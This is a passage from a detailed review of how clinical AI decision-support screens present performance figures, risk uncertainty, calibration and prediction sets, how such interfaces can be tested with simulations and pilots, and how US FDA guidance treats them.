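None of the differences between the two AI-assisted rounds was significant. The study can't isolate the effect of the performance figures, because the radiologists also saw the AI's prediction earlier in the second round and had more practice by then. With only eight radiologists, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

The figures might have had little influence partly because radiologists could reasonably attribute the gap to luck. On average, a radiologist learned that the AI had been right on 52 of 75 scans and that she had been right on 47 when working alone. More importantly, an average doesn't show when a radiologist should defer to the AI. In the second round, radiologists who overruled the AI were right only 35.3% of the time. They could have scored higher by always following it, but then they would have contributed nothing. To do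 better than the AI, they would have needed to know which scans it tended to misjudge.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which one group saw performance figures for a mock-up algorithm. The researchers chose values they considered good enough for clinical use, and all the diagnostic advice was correct. The experiment can therefore show whether such figures encourage people to accept correct advice, but not whether they help people reject wrong advice. In the large chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy before they started and still gave its predictions too little weight. Because all of them saw the figures, the experiment cannot show whether the figures affected their judgment.

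The evidence is very thin. Neither the prostate study nor the strep throat study shows whether population-level information helps clinicians overrule an AI when they should.

### Which figures might help

Error rates for subgroups could be more useful than an overall figure. In an invented example, an AI is right for 95% of 800 younger patients but only 65% of 200 older ones, or 89% overall. Clinicians are right for 80% of both groups. If they see only the overall figure, they have reason to follow the AI every time, which gives 890 right diagnoses out of 1,000. If they see both rates, they can follow the AI for younger patients and rely on their own judgment for older ones, which gives 920. The AI's errors with older patients are the kind of consistent error that explanations failed to guard against in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. A trial would need to test whether clinicians use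 subgroup figures this well.

Performance figures also have to come from patients like those the clinician treats. The prostate model's AUROC was 0.91 on the scans used to train it, but 0.73 and 0.79 on the two sets of test scans. A radiologist who saw only the training figure would trust the model far too much. Hospitals should show results from their own recent patients where they can, and update those results when the model changes.

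A hospital may have few patients in the relevant subgroup, however. If the software was wrong for 6 of 30 such patients, its observed error rate was 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Displaying "wrong in 6 of the last 30 patients like this" would be less misleading than "80% accurate" because it shows the clinician how little evidence there is.

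## How should predicted risk and model uncertainty be shown?

Suppose a calculator gives a woman a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next 10 years, with an interval of 5% to 25%. She has had a kidney transplant, but nobody in the data behind the calculator had. Her doctor normally offers a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when the risk is 10% or more. If the screen shows only "12%", it leaves out two of the three things the doctor needs to know:

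- The predicted probability is 12%. Of 100 people with the same recorded characteristics, about 12 should have a heart attack or stroke. Even if this figure is exactly right, nobody knows whether she will be one of the 12.
- The probability itself is uncertain. If the developers had happened to study different patients, the calculator might have given her 5% or 25%.
- The model may not apply to her. An interval calculated from people without transplants can't show how a transplant changes the risk.

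### Where the interval comes from

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes bootstrapping, a general way to calculate an interval. The developers draw a new sample at random from their original patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model on this sample and calculate the woman's risk again. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

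The width of the interval around a predicted risk depends heavily on how many patients' data were used to build the model. Riley and colleagues built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once from 40,830 patients and once from 500 of them. For one patient, the model built from 500 gave a risk of 24% with an interval of about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide most decisions.

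Uncertainty can also be stated as an effective number of similar patients, as described in *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, a news report on work by Thomassen and colleagues. The interval of 5% to 25% in the example is about what one would get from 42 similar patients, five of whom had an event. A doctor may find that easier to weigh than two percentages.

Bootstrapping doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from modeling choices, because every repetition uses the same ones. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* examined QRISK3, a heart-risk calculator that British general practitioners use widely. Among patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10%, a second model that allowed for differences between practices gave risks ranging from 7.2% to 13.7%. The two models performed equally well on the usual tests, so those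 tests couldn't show which figure was better for a given patient. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classed as needing a statin depending on the model. Most of these misclassifications depended on whether the model accounted for changes in heart disease rates over time.

Software needs a separate check to detect an unfamiliar patient. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested whether several measures of uncertainty could identify retinal scans showing diseases that were absent from a model's training data. A common measure, how evenly the model spreads its probability across the possible diagnoses, had an AUROC of 0.39. This is worse than guessing, and means the model tended to be more certain about diseases it had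 never seen than about familiar ones. The researchers' own method, which measures how well software can reconstruct the scan from the features the model uses, reached 0.98. However, the unfamiliar scans came from a different collection, so the method may partly have detected differences in the images unrelated to disease.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. Among patients given a 12% risk, about 12% should have the event. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't test calibration.

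In this invented example, three models rank three groups of patients identically, so they have the same AUROC. The doctor treats anyone with a displayed risk of 10% or more.

| Actual risk in the group | Calibrated model shows | Model that doubles the risk shows | Model that halves the risk shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| 8% | 8% | 16% (treated) | 4% |
| 16% | 16% (treated) | 32% (treated) | 8% |

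With the second model, the doctor treats a group whose risk is below her threshold, and with the third she treats nobody. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would see no difference between the models.

Riley and colleagues describe a real model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. In new data, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. A hospital could recalibrate such a model on its own patients. Until then, it could display the observed range next to the prediction, although that range applies to everyone with the same predicted risk, not specifically to patients who share one woman's characteristics.

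A model can also lose its calibration. Amusa and colleagues cite a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID pandemic and the hospital temporarily deactivated the model. They recommend prioritizing calibration and usefulness for decisions over ranking alone. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

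### Percentages, colors and trends

A calibrated risk can still mislead if the display hides part of it. The table shows the woman's 12% risk in six formats. The average risk for her age, 6%, is invented.

| Format | What the screen shows | What the doctor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 12% | The period and the group the figure refers to |
| Natural frequency | 12 of 100 similar people | In what respects they are similar |
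| Color band | Orange, for 10% to 20% | Whether she is near the top or bottom of the band |
| Risk category | "High risk" | Who decided that 10% was high |
| Trend line | 7%, 9%, then 12% over three years | Whether the rise is larger than the uncertainty |
| Comparison with an average patient | Twice the average | That her absolute risk is 12% |

There is strong evidence that relative figures affect how general practitioners respond to risk. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, 68% of them said they would take a drug that halved their risk of cardiovascular death over 10 years, but only 18% said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit the same drug, because halving a 2% risk leaves 1%. But the first question gave no starting risk, and the second also described survival instead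 of death, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. It does suggest that a relative figure such as "twice the average" should never appear without the absolute risk.

Most of the evidence for natural frequencies and pictograms (rows of figures with some colored in) comes from studies of the public. *How confident are medical students about making clinical decisions* cites randomized studies in which pictograms improved laypeople's and students' understanding of risk, but describes the benefit for medical professionals as unclear. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) also noted that there was little evidence on how best to present diagnostic information to doctors.

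A category such as "high risk" includes a judgment about when to act, and physicians disagree about that. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, some physicians recommended treatment in most of the simulated cases of raised eye pressure they read, while others recommended it in almost none. A label based on one threshold would therefore mislead physicians who use a different one.

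Color bands have a similar problem, since a cutoff at 10% puts 9.9% and 10.1% in different bands even though the risks are almost the same. The closest evidence comes from Fogliato's study of veterinary radiologists, who seemed to be anchored by a red triangle that appeared at 60% confidence. But the triangle marked a finding and wasn't part of a colored risk scale.

Trend lines appeal to clinicians who follow patients for years. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians rejected a single risk score in early design interviews because it didn't show how the disease had progressed. The final system showed risk over time, the main risk factors, a comparison with other patients and a written recommendation. When 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians tried it, their confidence rose significantly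 and their workload felt lighter, but their accuracy was about the same as without it, which makes the added confidence a doubtful benefit. The study tested all these features together, so it can't show what the trend line contributed.

Even a clear number may not help clinicians decide. *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians’ decision making in fictional patients* reports a randomized vignette trial about how long to treat patients with blood clots. Clinicians who saw calculated risks agreed with each other no more than those who didn't, and 24% of participants found the risks difficult to apply in practice. The anesthesiologists in Kappen's first trial had the same difficulty.

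### How a prediction set works

When software has to choose between several diagnoses, it can express doubt by listing more than one. A prediction set is a list built to contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate. The usual method is called conformal prediction, and *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes the steps for skin lesions, using about 500 cases that the model had not seen. A small invented example uses nine patients and a rate of 80%:

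1. The developers set aside nine patients with known diagnoses.
2. For each patient, they note the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. From highest to lowest, these are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
3. They take the eighth highest, 30%, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 48%, heart failure 35%, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) 12% and a lung clot 5%, the set is pneumonia and heart failure.

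The new patient brings the group to ten. If she comes from the same population as the other nine, the predicted probability of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It reaches the cut-off in eight of those places, so the set contains the true diagnosis 80% of the time.

For a rate of 90%, the developers would use the ninth highest probability, 10%, which would add COPD to the list. A higher rate therefore means longer lists. At the 80% rate, the list for a patient with a 90% probability of pneumonia would contain only one diagnosis, so the length of the list shows how uncertain the model is.

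The stated rate for prediction sets is an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D as meaning that there is a 95% probability the disease is B or D. That is too strong a claim about an individual patient. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of 900 patients with common diseases, but only 45 of 100 with rare ones. The overall rate is 90%, but a patient with a rare disease has only a 45% chance that the set includes it.

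Small calibration samples are another weakness. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn, so with only nine calibration patients, the actual coverage rate for later patients could easily be from about 57% to 96%. With 500, it would usually be between 77% and 83%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the new patient isn't like the calibration patients.

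Sets of possible answers have had mixed results in tests on stored cases. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set included the right answer for 79.7% of the cancer samples that the model's first choice got wrong. This figure means little without knowing how long the sets were, because a set that listed every possible answer would always include the right one. In one breast cancer case, the set showed that the tumor's HER2 status, which affects treatment, was unclear and needed another test. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that the sets exactly matched experts' labels for images of cervical cells only about a third of the time.

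It is unclear whether these lists help clinicians. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says there was no clear account of how prediction sets affect human decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) calls for randomized trials with radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses often followed it when it was wrong. However, those lists always had five entries and came with no stated rate of including the correct diagnosis.

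### When the system gives no answer

A system can also abstain. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) suggests that a system that gives advice on medical images should withhold recommendations below a confidence threshold, so that clinicians receive fewer but more reliable second opinions.

Suppose software makes 80 high-confidence predictions, of which 76 are correct, and 20 low-confidence predictions, of which 10 are correct. If it withholds the low-confidence predictions, the accuracy of the advice shown rises from 86% to 95%. Clinicians benefit only if they do better on those 20 cases without advice than with unreliable advice. They would also still see four incorrect high-confidence predictions, which may be hard to catch, as cancers can be on mammograms that software left unmarked.

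An empty space on the screen could mean that the software found no problem, abstained or hasn't finished. Penda Health added its green checkmark to remove a similar doubt. When the software abstains, it should therefore show that it has no answer and give the reason.

Certifying a very low error rate requires a lot of data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a system that recommends actions from medical images and checks whether the evidence supports a claim about severe errors. The system could certify an error rate of 5% in two of three settings, but couldn't certify 1% in any of them. This is partly because showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 relevant cases without a single error, compared with about 60 for 5%. The study needed still more cases because it tested several claims at once.

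### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Riley and colleagues argue that prediction models should show how uncertain their predictions are. A wide uncertainty interval can prompt a doctor to get more information, and it can reveal that a model has little information about some groups. They cite a model of emergency care after chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others. Members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty of their own predictions, and one called telling patients about it "ethically mandatory". The views of these patients and relatives don't show that clinicians make better decisions when they see an interval.

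Opponents reply that a predicted risk of 12% already expresses uncertainty, and that adding an interval makes a difficult conversation harder. Riley and colleagues take these objections seriously enough to advise against showing uncertainty to every patient by default.

A more technical objection is that the interval shouldn't affect a choice the doctor must make now. If the only options are to treat or not, the better one depends on the average of the plausible risks, however widely they spread. Calculating that average can change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would want a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The model's equation gave 5.1%, but the average of the plausible risks was 4.7%. Software could do this calculation without displaying an interval.

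The interval is more useful when the doctor can also order a test, ask a colleague or wait. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a 10% threshold for statins. An interval of 30% to 95% may not matter, because the doctor would treat at any risk in that range, but an interval of 5% to 30% does, because it includes risks on both sides of the threshold. The woman's interval of 5% to 25% also spans the threshold.

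Experiments show that clinicians respond to signs of uncertainty in an AI's output, but it is unclear whether this helps. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images, first alone, then with AI diagnoses, and then with probabilities as well. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probabilities.

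The researchers also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance, but the evidence for this is weak. Compared with advice that had no probability, accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points lower with high-confidence advice and 8.7 points lower with low-confidence advice. Yet the paper reports the smaller drop as significant (P = 0.020) and the larger one as not (P = 0.675), so the two P values may have been swapped. The stages also always came in the same order, and images that were difficult for the AI were probably difficult for clinicians too.

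Showing uncertainty can raise trust as well as lower it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of infected areas on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without it, and they spent about seven seconds less on each scan. Trust and review time don't measure whether the physicians noticed more of the AI's errors, and faster review would be a bad sign if they noticed fewer.

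*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. The task was staffing, not patient care, but confidence was unrelated to performance, so lower confidence isn't necessarily harmful. It is appropriate for a doctor to become less sure of a weak prediction, but a doctor who becomes less sure of every prediction loses useful advice. To determine whether showing uncertainty helps, a trial would have to show or hide it at random and measure how often doctors rely on weak predictions and on strong ones.

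Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to judge a model's classifications of blood cells, each shown with an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But the study had no comparison without scores, and half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged the experts to agree.

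*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore complicated uncertainty information and read the output as simply right or wrong. Clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians’ strategies to communicate risks to patients* explained uncertainty to patients in words and didn't report using confidence intervals. In a survey for *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), one of 42 nurses said they would be more inclined to use the tool if the range were smaller. Developers could mislead users by replacing a 95% interval with an 80% one, which is narrower for the same model, so the screen should state the interval's level.

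Clinicians can act on a model's uncertainty most easily when the software shows what causes it. Wang and colleagues describe a lung cancer model that wrongly gave a positive result for a 71-year-old man. Their method traced much of the uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes", and an oncologist said one would need to know how much he smoked. A doctor can ask that question straight away, but can't tell what to do next from an overall uncertainty score of 0.916.

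For the woman with the transplant, the warning that the data included no transplant patients should come before the 12%, or replace it. If she had no transplant, the screen could show "about 12 in 100 similar people, plausibly 5 to 25" and suggest a test that would narrow the range. When the whole range is on one side of the treatment threshold, the screen could show it only on request.

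## How can an interface be tested before it affects patients?

Of the 106 randomized trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only 31 reported any testing of the software's safety or accuracy. Four described errors in the software's performance, and three reported monitoring it during use. Some teams may have tested their software without reporting it, but without a report, readers can't tell whether a poor result came from the advice, the screen or a software fault.

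Suppose a hospital wants to warn doctors about low blood sugar, a common danger for patients on insulin. A model estimates each patient's chance of having low blood sugar overnight. If the chance is 20% or more, a panel beside the insulin order shows the estimate and recommends a lower evening dose. The hospital could test this alert in six stages, starting with the cheapest.

### Watching, inspecting and thinking aloud

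The design team first watches how staff order and give insulin now. They might find that doctors write the evening order at three in the afternoon, and that nurses, rather than doctors, notice when a patient skips dinner. A panel on the ordering screen would then appear too early and reach the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues cite field studies in which accurate algorithms failed because of poor lighting or slow internet connections. A team would also have to visit the site to discover these problems. But observation can't show how people will respond to a screen that doesn't exist yet, and staff may follow the rules more closely while being watched.

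Next, usability specialists inspect a mock-up against a list of rules. Typical rules are that a screen should use the users' own terms, help prevent errors and make them easy to undo. The specialists might notice that the panel's "Accept" button is where the ordering screen usually has "Cancel", or that doctors can accept or refuse the recommended dose but can't edit it. An inspection is quick and takes no clinicians' time. But it doesn't show whether doctors will believe the advice, and a specialist without clinical training may not realize that the panel covers the laboratory result a doctor would want to check.

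In a think-aloud session, a clinician works through a few cases with a prototype and describes her thoughts as she goes. This can expose misunderstandings that the designers didn't foresee. For example, a doctor might read "20%" as the recommended cut in the dose instead of the chance of low blood sugar. If 1 in 5 doctors would make this mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten participants will make it. If only 1 in 50 would, the chance is 18%, so designers could miss a rare but dangerous misreading.

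Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that thinking aloud can also change how people approach a task, adds mental effort, and produces little that researchers can count. Recording what participants do on the screen gives researchers more to count. When Zhu and colleagues tested their system, such records showed that senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively than junior ones.

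### Why the AI has to be wrong sometimes

In a simulation, clinicians treat invented patients with the alert running, and researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong. If every recommendation were right, researchers couldn't distinguish a doctor who accepted them all without looking from one who checked each dose. In a test of the insulin alert, for example, the alert might wrongly recommend a lower dose for a patient who has just started steroids, which raise blood sugar.

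If the real model is wrong 5% of the time, 54% of participants in a 12-case simulation with the same error rate would see no errors. If half the advice were wrong, participants would soon learn to distrust it and check everything, which they probably wouldn't do at work. Researchers often choose a rate in between. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical care, each participant saw nine right and three wrong recommendations about blood transfusions and neurosurgery. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues had the same 25% error rate.

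The system should give correct advice on the first case or two, so that participants have some reason to trust it. After that, errors should appear at unpredictable points, and their number should vary between participants so that nobody can work out when the last one has passed. Participants should know that the system can be wrong, but not how often. The errors should resemble the model's own mistakes, which the team can find by running the model on past patients.

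A simulation deliberately includes wrong advice more often than doctors would see it on the ward, so its overall accuracy doesn't apply there. The team should report how often doctors accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Even these rates may not carry over, since doctors are probably less watchful when only one recommendation in 20 is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving one group wrong advice in 10% of cases and another group in 30%, then comparing how often each group rejects the wrong advice.

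Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge whether patients would need urgent care. The researchers argue that evaluations should test how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A test of the insulin alert would therefore include slightly wrong doses as well as obviously dangerous ones.

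### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a room with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise the doses. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

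The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation was always safe. When the team tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93% of the ratings matched the researchers' safe or unsafe labels.

| Simulated intensive care | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
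|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion (40% before seeing any advice) | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of times the eyes rested on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average for each explanation | 75 | 94 |

The study's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who would have let the treatment go ahead and only asked for a senior opinion. The percentages imply that doctors would have let unsafe treatment go ahead 13 times, and that they asked for a senior opinion in about seven of those cases. They asked about as often across all cases of unsafe advice, so the requests aren't good evidence that these doctors had noticed the danger.

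Even 83% may be too high for a real unit. The errors were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and a direct question about stopping the treatment may have made them more suspicious. They also rejected many safe recommendations, though not necessarily wrongly, because their own initial doses varied widely.

The simulation also showed how doctors responded to pressure from a colleague, which a written case could not. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the treatment. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe advice.

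The eye-tracking results come from the 19 doctors whose equipment worked properly. When the advice was unsafe, they looked at the AI screen about 37% more, mostly at the recommendation itself. They didn't look significantly more at the explanations, and they didn't go back to the chart or monitor more often to investigate. This is limited evidence against explanations as a safeguard, because the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so studying them would have done little to help doctors tell good advice from bad. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference.

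The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone miss important behavior. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of use, since a paragraph takes longer to read than a simple chart. In a test of the insulin alert, eye tracking could show whether a doctor who accepted a lower dose had looked at the latest blood sugar result, but not whether she had thought about it.

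### Can programmed clinicians replace real ones?

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) is a test environment with no human participants. It uses 276 recorded clinical interviews and displays an AI's estimates of the severity of each patient's depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Simulated psychologists confirm, raise or lower the estimates, or defer the decision. The researchers ran 480,000 simulated decisions across 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and decision policy. Acceptance of the AI's estimates rose by 22.9 percentage points when an override required an extra confirmation step.

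This result doesn't show that real psychologists would respond the same way. In the published algorithm, the program gives each action a probability and picks one at random. If it picks an override whose probability is below a set level, it changes the override to a confirmation. The rise in acceptance therefore seems to follow from a rule the researchers wrote. That rule doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, so higher acceptance could mean more errors.

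The researchers also conclude that the extra step adds very little time, because 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds. But this measures the speed of the software, since no psychologist could read the screen that quickly.

SimClinician is more useful for finding technical faults. It operates the same buttons a clinician would use, so it can expose a broken control or a missing log entry. It also showed that the AI's PTSD probabilities were poorly calibrated. A team could send thousands of artificial insulin orders through the panel to check that the pharmacy receives the dose the doctor accepted. Cenacchi and colleagues warn against mistaking simulated gains for clinical benefit and recommend a small pilot with clinicians next.

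### Silent running and a supervised pilot

The team can next run the model on live records without showing its output to staff, as Vanderbilt did with its suicide-risk model before the trial of the pop-up and icon. This would show how many insulin alerts each doctor would receive and whether the data arrive in time. For example, the team might find that a third of the alerts would appear after the nurse had given the dose. But this test can't show how anyone would respond to an alert.

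It can also make the model look worse than it is, because doctors are still treating the patients. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would have low blood sugar on the dose first ordered. Doctors notice the danger in 25 of them and lower the dose in time. Only 15 patients have low blood sugar, so the positive predictive value appears to be 15% instead of 40%. For the 25 whose dose was lowered, the alert would have been right but unnecessary, like a sepsis alert for a patient already on antibiotics.

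The last stage is a pilot on one ward for a few weeks. A pharmacist checks every dose that a doctor changes because of the alert before the nurse gives it, and the team can switch the alert off at any time. During the pilot, the team can see how the alert works on a night shift, how doctors and nurses discuss it, and what shortcuts they invent. The pilot will probably miss rare harms. If doctors accept 60 recommendations and none causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 5%. The pharmacist's checks also make the pilot safer than ordinary use will be.

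### Would doctors behave the same way on a ward?

Doctors in a simulation know that someone is watching, have no other patients and can't hurt anyone. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the competing demands of a real intensive care unit. These differences could affect the results in either direction. Doctors with fewer distractions should catch more errors, but some may take less care when the patient is a mannequin.

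The best test would measure the same clinicians using the same display in the laboratory and in patient care, but few such studies exist. The usability study at NYU Langone Health and the Vanderbilt trial allow a rough comparison, since clinicians often missed or ignored the passive display in both. But the hospitals and messages were different, and nobody could have predicted Vanderbilt's 4% screening rate from the laboratory result.

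A bad result in a simulation is probably more informative than a good one. A doctor who overlooks the insulin panel in a quiet room is unlikely to notice it while covering 40 patients at night, but one who catches a planted error in the simulation might still miss a similar one on the ward.

The pilot lets a hospital check whether doctors reject wrong advice as often on the ward as they did in the simulation. Nobody should plant dangerous advice on a ward, but the model will make some mistakes of its own, and the hospital can record how doctors respond while the pharmacist stops those mistakes from reaching patients. If doctors rejected 80% of wrong advice in the simulation but only 50% in the pilot, the hospital would know not to rely on the simulated figure. The comparison would be fair only if the mistakes were about equally easy to spot.

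### What a single session can't measure

A simulation lasts about an hour, but doctors may use an alert for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, argue that trials often misjudge the effect of AI advice because people's reliance on it changes with use. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed accounted for this change.

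They define four effects, which this table illustrates with invented results from the sixth month of a trial.

| Doctors' access to the AI | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Received it for the first time in month six | 80% |
| Had it throughout | 76% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 66% |

- The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 10 points (80 − 70).
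- The habituation effect is the difference between regular and first-time users, here −4 points (76 − 80). Regular users may have stopped checking the advice, or started ignoring it.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, here 6 points (76 − 70). This is what the hospital gains if everyone uses the AI all the time.
- The skilling effect is the change in unaided performance after regular use, here −4 points (66 − 70). A negative figure would indicate the loss of skill that Budzyń and colleagues suspected among Polish endoscopists.

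A single session measures roughly the immediate effect, so in this example it would make the AI look considerably better than it would be in regular use.

A longer trial can also give the wrong answer if researchers randomize, case by case, whether doctors see the advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and doctors who always use it come to agree with it 20 percentage points more often than first-time users. Doctors who see it in only half their cases might increase their agreement by just 10 points. Each 10-point rise in agreement makes 8% of decisions newly right and 2% newly wrong, so the trial would underestimate the AI's long-term benefit by 6 percentage points. The regular users are more accurate only because they follow a mostly correct AI more often, including when it is wrong.

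Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some clinicians always have the AI and some never do. Some gain access during the trial and others lose it, at different times. Researchers can then estimate all four effects by comparing the groups during the same period. The software runs silently for clinicians without access, so researchers still know what it would have recommended.

This design needs many clinicians. A trial with five periods would have ten groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's computer simulations, where clinicians gradually relied on the AI more, the design needed at least 175 clinicians to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization when reliance changed a lot, and about 3,700 when it changed little. A hospital that wants to know only the global effect would do better to assign each clinician to work either always with the AI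 or always without it. The method also assumes that clinicians don't influence each other and that the algorithm stays the same, so it doesn't suit language models that adapt to their users.

A ward with 20 doctors can't run such a trial. It could still repeat the insulin simulation after six months, with new planted errors, and compare the regular users with doctors who have just joined.

### What to record

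DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Researchers who follow it report the software version, its inputs and outputs, who used it, and what training those users had. They also report how often users agreed with the AI, why users departed from its advice, what errors occurred, and how users' performance changed with experience.

Under IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard for medical devices, a manufacturer preparing a device for release has to document who will use it and where, which mistakes users could make, and which of those could cause harm. It then has to test the finished interface with representative users on the tasks where a mistake would be dangerous. For the insulin alert, the documentation should include the risk that a doctor reads "20%" as a cut in the dose, the change the team made to prevent it, and evidence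 that the change worked.

Neither document specifies what share of wrong recommendations users must catch. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* makes a similar criticism of broader AI frameworks, which call for human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. A hospital should therefore set its own minimum before the simulation begins. Otherwise, it will be tempted to accept whatever share users catch.

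## What do regulators and courts expect of the interface?

In the United States, the design of a screen can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software behind it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some CDS from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies if it meets four criteria, explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force:

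1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments.
2. It uses medical information, such as a recorded diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. Advice for patients doesn't qualify.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

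Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. Under the first criterion, software for reading mammograms or X-rays is a device however clearly it presents the reasons for its output. Drug-interaction warnings, preventive-care reminders and order sets usually qualify for the exemption, so FDA never reviews many of the alerts that clinicians override most often.

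### Lists, single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. FDA reads the third criterion as allowing software to list options, ranked or unranked, but not to give one specific output or directive. Under an exception added in the revision, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

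The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". FDA's examples don't make its meaning clear. One example is software that recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a condition for which several plans are often reasonable.

The preference for lists presumably reflects the idea that options leave more room for judgment. The randomized sepsis experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because physicians who saw a single recommendation did at least as well as those who saw options to consider.

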